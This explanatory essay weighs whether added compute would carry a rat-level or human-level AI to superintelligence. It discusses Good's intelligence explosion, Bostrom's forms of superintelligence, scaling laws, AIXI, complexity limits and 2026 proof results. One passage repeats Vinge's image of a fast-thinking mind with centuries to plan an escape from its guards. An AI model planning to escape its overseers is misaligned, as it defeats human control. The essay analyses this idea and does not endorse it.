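# Does more computing power turn a rat-level or human-level AI into a godlike superintelligence?

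## What the question asks and where it came from

In debates about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, people often rely on the claim that once an AI system reaches some level of general ability, such as a rat's or a human's, more computing power will carry it smoothly to an intelligence far beyond any person's. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Better methods do the same job with less calculation, so researchers also speak of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold every year.

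Human-level AI means a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. In their DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually every task, and they picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A godlike superintelligence would have no important limits on what it could work out or bring about. Someone can accept that one of these is possible and reject the next. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they also hold that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation constrain any machine.

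### A rat's start and a human's start

The claim has two versions, and the rat-level version requires more of compute. A rat can learn a maze and remember which food made it ill, but it has no language or arithmetic. Compute would have to give a rat-level system abilities it lacks, including the ability to do research. A human-level system already has those abilities and might outdo every person just by using them faster, or in a million places at once.

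Suppose a system solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and someone can recognise a correct answer. Sixty attempts then give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). At 1% per attempt, the same chance takes about 300 attempts. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a 1% or 5% chance is very valuable to anyone who can retry. But more attempts don't help if the chance is zero, as it is for a rat trying to prove a theorem.

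### Five ways to spend compute

Developers can use more computing power to make a model larger, train it for longer, let it think longer about each problem, run it faster, or run more copies of it. These uses would have very different effects on a rat-level AI.

A larger model has more parameters, which CeSIA's AI safety textbook describes as the tunable numbers inside it. The closest biological counterpart is a bigger brain. Extra size could in principle give a rat new abilities, since a larger network can store more and combine more of what it stores. That depends on whether the way a rat's brain is organized lets it use the extra tissue.

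Longer training is harder to translate into animal terms. It could correspond to a longer life, in which a rat would learn many more mazes. But training an AI system also does some of the work that evolution did for animals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this comparison on behalf of believers in scaling in *Will scaling work?* (Patel 2023), a debate between two invented characters that presents the genome as a compressed record of hundreds of millions of years of training. On that reading, more training for a rat-level AI resembles more evolution, which did get from small early mammals to people. But evolution also changed the layout of the brain, while ordinary training only adjusts the parameters within a layout that engineers chose beforehand.

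Test-time compute is the compute a trained model uses while working on a problem, for example on longer reasoning. A rat that could pause for a year at a fork in a maze might compare more routes, but it would still only be comparing routes. If its brain ran faster, it would make the same choice sooner. With a thousand copies, it could search a thousand corridors at once, which would help if one of those corridors held the cheese.

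Digital copies do have one advantage over a colony of rats. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical systems can pool what they learn at high bandwidth, even by averaging the changes learning makes to their parameters. This in effect gives one system more training. So the rat version depends almost entirely on size and training, while the human version can use all five.

### Good's machines

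Both versions go back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby and only about a million of those years went into the human form. On this view, a lizard's handicap is its small brain. For many times the expense, people could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

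Good gave no measurements to support these estimates, and the evolutionary argument for them is shaky. The time natural selection took to find a design is poor evidence of how much computation the design needs, or of how much of the last million years went into rearranging the brain rather than enlarging it. Good saw some of the difficulty, and wondered in a note whether a brain above a certain number of neurons would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can. That would explain why people are not more intelligent, though he preferred more ordinary explanations, such as the weight of the head. He also considered that machines might have a ceiling and remain uninspired by the standards of gifted people, but thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

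The better-known argument is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Step by step:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

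Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition in the fourth step is only implicit in Good's text. The repetition is also the weakest part of the argument, because it requires the improvements to stay large, which Good assumed. The third step follows from the definition, but a series of machines can improve at every generation and still gain little overall. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20.

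The argument also starts with a machine that already surpasses every human. Good separately guessed how to get there. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, it was fairly probable that "at double the cost" the machine could be ultraintelligent. This is the most optimistic form of the claim about human-level AI.

### Vinge's dog and Bostrom's three forms

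The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence was coming and would transform everything, but he did not think speed alone would produce the important kind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. Even that would be formidable, since a prisoner thinking a million times faster than the guards would have about 2,700 years to plan an escape for each day that passed for them. "Strong superhumanity" would be different in kind, which he illustrated by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. In an aside, he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

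Vinge's thought experiment is persuasive only about speed. The dog's mind gets no bigger and receives no new kind of training, so someone who believes more computing power would turn a rat-level AI into a superintelligence can accept the argument and reply that size and training are the uses of that power that matter. Vinge's aside does suggest that a change of design might make extra speed valuable where before it was nearly worthless.

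The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

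Making a mind faster is not equivalent to adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one would. A group needs work that it can divide, and its members have to spend effort on communication. But speed has a drawback too. *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the guide, records the writer Kevin Kelly's point that faster thought soon ends up waiting for slower processes.

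Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. This is probably the best reason to treat the human version of the claim separately from the rat version, because a million fast human-level researchers could work on designing a better mind and a million fast rats could not. In a 2009 piece for Edge, Bostrom also wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than processing power and memory.

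His comparison with animals has critics. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

### Four shapes of progress

An AI's ability could respond to more compute in several ways, whatever its starting point. Suppose ability has a numerical score and a developer increases compute tenfold three times.

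| Units of compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Diminishing returns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ceiling at 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.375 |
| Stall, then a jump | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

With steady gain, every extra unit of compute adds one point. With diminishing returns, each extra unit adds less than the one before. Here the second point takes 9 more units, the third 90 and the fourth 900. In the ceiling row, each step closes half the remaining distance to 10. In the last row, nothing happens until the system crosses some threshold.

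Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling, though people often infer one from them. The second row follows the formula *ability = 1 + log₁₀(compute)*, which has no upper bound, so 10^(*A*−1) units of compute will reach any score *A*. At a billion units this row reaches 10, a score the ceiling row never reaches, even though the ceiling row was well ahead for most of the way. Diminishing returns do mean that each further point takes more compute than the last. If the world can supply only a million units, the second row stops at 7 because there is no more compute to add.

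A ceiling may be too high to matter. Ord observes that growth which looks exponential often turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which flattens at some finite height, but that the flattening may come only many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Someone worried about superintelligence has much less reason to care whether a ceiling exists than how far it is from human ability.

The first two rows are also less different than they look. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, and rescoring the steady row by counting the digits in each number gives exactly the diminishing row. Both are smooth paths, meaning that gains arrive predictably, without a long stall or a sudden jump. The choice of scale matters less once the score stands for something people care about, such as the share of research problems a system can solve. At a tenfold increase a year, each column of the table is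 one year. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability will then grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

### Where the disagreement lies

In December 2026, this question applies to existing machines. AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time, and they have moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues, who list both results, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level. That puts them far above rat level and somewhere near human level.

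People hold four main positions on what more compute will do for AI. One is that capability keeps rising with compute. Gwern Branwen's essay on the *scaling hypothesis* gives the boldest form of this view, in which intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. Others agree that capability keeps rising but think each further gain takes far more compute than the last, as the title of the LessWrong essay on logarithms implies.

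A third camp holds that intelligence is bounded, or that it is not a single quantity that can keep increasing. People outside this camp accept part of this view. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is not, but still maintains that there are levels AI has not reached.

The remaining position is that design sets the limit, so a flawed system stays flawed however much hardware it gets. The sceptic in Patel's debate compares giving it more hardware to adding jet fuel to an aeroplane in the hope of reaching the moon. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who denies that scaling language models alone will lead to human-level AI. However, the article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

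Five kinds of evidence bear on the choice between them. Measurements of AI systems show how much each increase in compute has improved performance, often as a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates performance to a model's size, data or compute. Animal brains and differences in human ability show how much larger brains help. Cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, test the design position, because they should persist if more hardware cannot fix a design flaw. Better reasoning helps more on some tasks than others, since some outcomes are random or depend on information that nobody has. Finally, if AI can keep improving its own design, a bad design may be only a temporary obstacle, which compute would help remove.

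## The case that capability keeps rising with compute

People who hold this view often point to the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from seventy years of that research that general methods which exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to assume their computing power will stay fixed, so they improve programs by building in their own knowledge. Then far more computation becomes available, often soon after the project ends, and a simpler program that can use it does better.

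The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge always helps at first and later holds progress back, while search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily".

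This is good evidence about which methods work best, but weaker evidence that they can improve without limit, since a speech recogniser can't do better than a perfect transcript. People also had to invent the general methods before anyone could scale them.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen turned Sutton's lesson into a prediction in May 2020, just after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. The model was 117 times larger than its predecessor, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of internet text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen admits to having expected the gains from size to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not faded at GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do that.

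Branwen's explanation is that neural networks learn the easiest solution that works. A network trained on a few sums will memorise the answers, because that is easier than finding the rule for addition. With enough sums, storing all the answers takes more room than storing the rule, so training starts to favour the rule. Similarly, video game agents trained on hundreds of levels learn each one separately and get worse at the others, but agents trained on thousands begin to cope with levels they have never seen. If this is right, scale can produce abilities that no designer put in, which a rat-level system would need to become superintelligent.

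The essay also gives a reason to distrust curves that seem to flatten. One way to score a text predictor is to count the bits it needs per character, with fewer being better. Random guessing takes 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Learning that a woman called Janelle is "she" rather than "he" saves less than 0.02 bits because such cases are rare, but any reader would notice the mistake. People need about 0.7 bits, and Branwen thinks the last few tenths contain most of what we would call reasoning. So even as gains in prediction shrink, gains in ability could hold steady or grow.

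Drops in a model's error might also bring no new abilities. Branwen had long doubted the argument because a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or might need more text than exists. GPT-3 removed much of that doubt, but Branwen still answered "I don't know" when asked what abilities a further 30% drop in error would bring.

The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a simple architecture that scales, they only need to make it larger and train it on more data to get sophisticated behaviour. Branwen attributed to DeepMind a weaker version, in which researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of a mammal's brain. He summarised a human-level AI on this view as a rat-level one, "just more so", since every part can be scaled up and no special ingredient separates people from rodents.

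This is the plainest form of the rat-level claim, and the success of language models does not really test it. Those models learned from human writing from the start and never went through a rat-like stage. Their progress is therefore better evidence about scaling up a system that already has language than about whether scaling up a system that can solve mazes would give it language.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took the idea further in 2023 in *The White House agrees you have a small brain*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. A digital brain doesn't have to live on what its owner eats or fit through a birth canal, as a human brain does. Hoel thinks it likely that "there just isn't any limit to how smart things can get" with brains ten, a hundred or a thousand times larger than ours. He accepts that a shortage of data or money could temporarily stall progress, but sees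 no evidence that larger brains and more data ever stop helping. That may be true of every size anyone has tried, but it is weak evidence about sizes a thousand times larger.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues makes a more careful case, starting from human-level AI. Current models are already superhuman at many things, so the first system to match the median person on most tasks would far exceed that level on many of them.

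Their superintelligence has to be broad, which rules out systems like AlphaGo that excel in a single domain. They require it to beat the large groups of experts described earlier, and would expect it to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. They also considered a stricter definition, under which a system counts only if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to the results.

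Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, and argue that all six grow with compute.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | Longer reasoning, or more lines of reasoning at once, in the same time |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more material in use than a person can |
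| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer |
| Lossless copying | Starting, pausing or restoring a system along with everything it has learned |
| Sharing of experience | Passing on what one copy has learned to the others at high bandwidth |

People benefit from faster computers too, but much less, so the gap should widen as compute grows. Most of the table is about doing the same thinking faster or in more places. Memory and shared experience are the most likely to let a single system work out something it otherwise couldn't. But Genewein and colleagues report a doubt about even these from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He argues that people have to form compact abstractions because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. A machine without that limit might not need such abstractions and so might never learn to form them. Training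 on human writing seems to supply some of ours, but it is unclear whether these are enough.

The speed advantage is the easiest to put a number on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, do so in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* on the book's companion site:

1. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second.
2. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second.
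3. Suppose that reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes 1,000 switches, one after another.
4. The hardware could then get through a million spikes in sequence each second, which is 10,000 times as many as a neuron.

At that rate, a year of human thought would take about 53 minutes. The assumption of 1,000 switches is meant to be generous, but the two writers don't claim it is enough to simulate a neuron in full. They also leave out deciding whether a neuron should fire, although they would be surprised if that needed many more than 1,000 sequential steps. A larger omission is the number of transistors and the amount of power such a mind would need. The figure is best read as a rough guide to what today's switching speeds permit.

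Yudkowsky and Soares think machines could come close to the physical limits on thought wherever human brains fall short of them. They expect machines to think better as well as faster, but they give no similar calculation for the quality of thought. Speed alone would produce only what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

### A million fast copies

Even if no single AI system ever got beyond human level, growing compute would still let developers run millions or billions of copies, each working orders of magnitude faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that these copies together would fall short of superintelligence. On this argument, whether scaling is enough matters less than whether the world can keep supplying the money, chips and energy.

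In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends allow developers to run about 25 times as many copies of the model each year. At that rate, a developer who could run 1,000 human-level systems today could run 625,000 in two years and over 15 million in three.

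The DeepMind report's standard is the work of thirty thousand experts over ten years, which is 300,000 years of work. A million copies running at ten times human speed would far exceed that amount, doing 10 million years of work every year. But the standard requires expert work, and the copies are only guaranteed to match a median person on most tasks. A million people of average mathematical ability probably couldn't prove what ten thousand mathematicians could. The argument is stronger if the first human-level systems are as uneven as Genewein and colleagues expect, because many of the copies' skills would then be well above expert level from the start.

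Copies of one model may also add little to each other. The earlier calculation, in which sixty attempts at a 5% chance gave about 95%, holds only if the attempts are independent. If every copy can solve only the same five problems out of a hundred, sixty copies will still solve only those five. Human organisations are strong largely because their members differ. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether a group of identical language models can gain in the same way, and they note that today's groups of AI agents seem to benefit more from working in parallel than from specialising.

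In 1999 Kasparov played a chess game against "the world", in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this game to show how much one better mind can be worth, and they expect developers to gain more from making models smarter than from running more of them. If they are right, running more copies is a weaker route to greater capability, and the argument from copies is a fallback in case models stop getting smarter.

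But choosing a chess move is hard to divide into parts, and a public vote is a poor way to organise people. Writing software or searching through many candidate drugs is much easier to divide. Copies can also specialise. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a developer could put one copy through many lifetimes of simulated practice in a speciality, then run thousands of copies of that specialist. A system in charge could communicate with every member of the group directly, without layers of managers. So the argument is convincing for work that someone can split up and check, which includes a good deal of engineering and some mathematics. Extra copies help little with a problem that needs one new idea if they all miss it.

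### A scale that runs past human level

Two authors of the DeepMind report, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had much earlier proposed a way of measuring intelligence that makes no reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward is finite. An environment is any program that responds to what the agent does and gives it rewards, so it might be a maze or a simulated economy. V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K, known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Some such weighting is unavoidable, as Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), because there are infinitely many environments and no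 way to count them all equally.

If there are just two environments, one 3 bits long and the other 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. An agent that earns 0.6 and 1.0 gets the same score, so agents with very different abilities can rank equally on this measure. Specialists score poorly, though. Legg and Hutter told the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) that IBM's Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, would get a very weak score.

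AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, initially giving higher probability to those computed by shorter programs. It updates these probabilities with everything it observes, then chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average across the hypotheses, taking into account what it might learn along the way. No agent can beat AIXI's weighted average across all the environments, though some can beat it in particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine, the idealised computer used to count program lengths.

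The scale runs from very simple adaptive agents up to AIXI, and nothing in the mathematics marks the human level as special. Some algorithms that approximate AIXI are also guaranteed to improve with more compute. Genewein and colleagues take this to suggest that intelligence is a continuum along which machines can in principle keep moving, past the human level towards AIXI. This seems right as an argument against a natural barrier at human level. If there is such a barrier, it has to come from the way people build AI systems.

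This measure doesn't show how far above us the scale goes. AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence has a ceiling on this measure. Differences between scores are also hard to interpret because of the weighting. An environment whose program is 100 bits longer gets about 10³⁰ times less weight, so an agent could become vastly better at complicated tasks while its score hardly changed. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and they acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters in our world.

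### Why brute force is not enough

AIXI is incomputable, so no computer could run it exactly, however fast or large. The score is incomputable too, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure in its pure form is unsuitable for evaluating real agents.

The approximations are computable but need an impractical amount of computing power. The simplest kind tries every possible program up to some length, and each extra bit doubles the number of programs. There are about 2 billion programs of up to 30 bits and about 2 trillion of up to 40. Well before 300 bits, there are more programs than atoms in the observable universe. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this kind of search could lengthen its programs by only about 3.3 bits a year, even ignoring the time each program takes to run. Branwen likewise complained that elegant universal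 algorithms need "computers bigger than the universe".

The same difficulty arises in ordinary problems. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so searching exhaustively one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work. Genewein and colleagues concede that adding compute to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Strong programs succeed because they ignore nearly all the possibilities, using good starting assumptions, rules of thumb and estimates of how promising a position is.

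This weakens Sutton's case for search more than his case for learning. A program that plays against itself can use compute to learn which positions are promising, which makes the compute it later uses for search more effective. Genewein and colleagues think something like this could be happening in language models. Training a very large model to predict a wide range of text may be a practical approximation of the prediction half of AIXI, and compute used for planning when the model runs would supply the other half. They call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

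They also warn that a shortcut that narrows a search by making an assumption can rule out the best answer, and that no amount of extra compute will then find it. Overall, they think compute is enough in theory to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In practice, they think individual models will also need new ideas, though large groups of copies might get there without new ideas.

Genewein and colleagues rule out a godlike machine, but they add that the known limits on any machine rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Provably perfect chess would require a search too large even for a superintelligence, but chess engines play far better than any human without such a search.

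## The case that each further gain costs far more

Many people agree that capability keeps rising with compute but expect each gain to take more compute than the last, roughly as in the diminishing-returns row of the earlier table. They think a machine can pass human level, but a superintelligence may need more hardware than anyone can build.

### Ratings in chess

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to make this argument in a January 2018 series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of the programs' algorithms both grew exponentially. Ratings rose by about the same number of points each year, but each rise came with a larger increase in effective compute than the one before.

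Chess uses the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 100 points above the opponent should score about 64%. A 400-point lead raises that to about 91%, and an 800-point lead to about 99%.

Felten then applied this to Good's intelligence explosion. If designing machines is like chess, a machine's intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. A machine at 1,000 units would improve only three times as fast as one at 10 units, and a machine at a million only six times as fast. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design has returns like these, though he said nobody could know for sure. Machines could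 still far surpass people on this model, since T log T never levels off, but it would take a long time.

This argument depends partly on measuring progress in Elo, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds against any fixed opponent exponentially. If it goes from 400 points below a grandmaster to 400 points above, its expected score against that grandmaster rises from 9% to 91%. Whether that counts as slow progress depends on whether one cares about the rating or about winning games.

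The pattern also appears outside games. Thompson and colleagues (2022) studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), they found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains on each field's own measures. This is better evidence than chess alone, because weather forecasts are judged against the actual weather rather than rated against an opponent. But a new method can break such a trend. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far more accurately than earlier methods by learning from known structures, without simulating how each protein folds.

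### Naam's square law

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that returns diminish because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size, so doubling the size quadruples the time.

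Naam applied this to AI, writing that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2. The AI can do twice as much work as the team, but twice the work produces a successor with an intelligence of only √2, or about 1.4, which is roughly 70% of 2. By the same reasoning, though, the team could only have built an AI with an intelligence of 1, not 2.

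A follow-up post by Naam uses more consistent definitions. In its model, the work needed to create a mind is the square of that mind's intelligence. A team of intelligence 1 does 4 units of work to create a mind of intelligence 2. The new mind does twice as much work in the same time, or 8 units, so it can create a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. The next two rounds reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4 without passing it. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that rises faster than linearly with intelligence prevents a runaway.

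Gwern Branwen quotes both posts in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and disputes nearly every step. The 70% figure can't be literally right, because an AI could easily "design" a mind exactly as intelligent as itself by copying itself. More importantly, Naam keeps the computing power fixed. If the hardware available for each round doubles along with the AI's ability, the same square law gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the limit of 4 came from the fixed hardware. Branwen also points out that neither Good nor Vinge needed improvement to go on forever, only to end well above human level.

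This is a good answer to Naam's claim that improvement must converge, but someone still has to supply twice as much hardware every round.

### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Naam argued more broadly that the computation needed for many real problems grows faster than N². In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, the best method known to work in every case takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities. Ten times the compute therefore lets it handle only about three more cities. If most of what an intelligent agent does gets harder at this rate, even a vastly better computer would plan only slightly better than a person.

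Branwen replies that such results cover exact answers to the worst cases, and that people rarely need those. Researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Real maps are much easier than the worst case, and a nearly perfect route is usually good enough. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot doesn't have to see as well as a human worker.

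Branwen also replies that two systems can face the same curve and still differ enormously in speed, through better code and specialised chips. How much this helps depends on the curve. A thousandfold speed advantage lets a system handle an N² problem about 32 times larger, but it adds only about ten cities to a search that takes 2^n steps for n cities.

Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2,882. That gap gives Komodo about 94% of the points in single games, and Branwen calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The argument is convincing for contests, where a slightly better player can take the whole prize, but it applies less well to something like drug discovery, where a slightly better prediction may be only slightly more useful.

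Approximation also has diminishing returns. Branwen notes that the last fraction of a percentage point of perfection can take enormous amounts of computation. So the reply works best where a rough answer already has most of the value.

The former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold made a related argument about mathematics. He wrote that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who can push forward the boundary of such problems "need never fear for lack of work". Branwen answered that chess and Go are computationally hard in this sense, and that machines had already mastered both. AI has since solved hard problems in mathematics too. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and soon afterwards Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture that complexity theorists had pursued since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026)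 relates in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The worst-case difficulty of finding proofs was a poor guide to which proofs a machine could find.

### The complexity results of 2026

The conjecture, called VP ≠ VNP, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from any square grid of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, so no AI can avoid this growth by finding a cleverer formula.

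A more practical limit concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training a neural network. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices needs about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. In autumn 2026 OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, first by finding a method that reaches it and then by showing that no method can beat it. Many had expected 2, the lowest conceivable value, since any method has to produce n² numbers. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes both parts of the proof.

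The result is a gain, because 2.25 is lower than any exponent that people had reached. But it also sets a limit, because exact multiplication of n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions at every size, even if additions aren't counted. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. So no AI, however intelligent, can reduce the schoolbook number at that size by more than a factor of 2,000.

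An AI could still accept approximate answers, use matrices that are mostly zeros, or find a design that needs fewer multiplications. The floor applies to each exact multiplication and doesn't limit how much an AI can learn from a given number of them. Maier expects no change to practical computing, because the exponent describes how the count grows as matrices get ever larger.

Another result disproved a lower limit on computing steps that many researchers had believed in. The task in a 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic independently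 proved this false in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

In practice the problem is as hard as ever. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a lower threshold of about 2^6000 variables for any algorithm built on the same kind of grid, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

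The new algorithms also don't help with Naam's own example, the travelling salesman problem. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers can also fall back on a weaker assumption, that the exponent can't shrink to a smaller power of n such as n^0.9. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues argue that this assumption remains plausible and show that it supports the usual method of proving other problems hard.

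These results weaken arguments that rely on unproved hardness assumptions, since this one lasted 27 years before AI overturned it. The proved lower bounds are permanent, but they tell us little about how hard it is to make an AI more capable. Nobody has shown that designing a better mind requires computing matrix permanents or solving the worst cases of 3-SAT, so Naam's N² is still only an analogy.

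### Thorstad's objections to fast growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improving systems will then keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

His first objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is fair against someone who predicts that intelligence will grow a thousandfold, especially if they can't say what that would mean. It is much weaker against the claim that AI will pass the best humans at most intellectual work, which is no longer extraordinary when machines are settling famous conjectures. The objection also can't settle much alone, because how extraordinary it would be for intelligence to grow fast depends on his other four objections.

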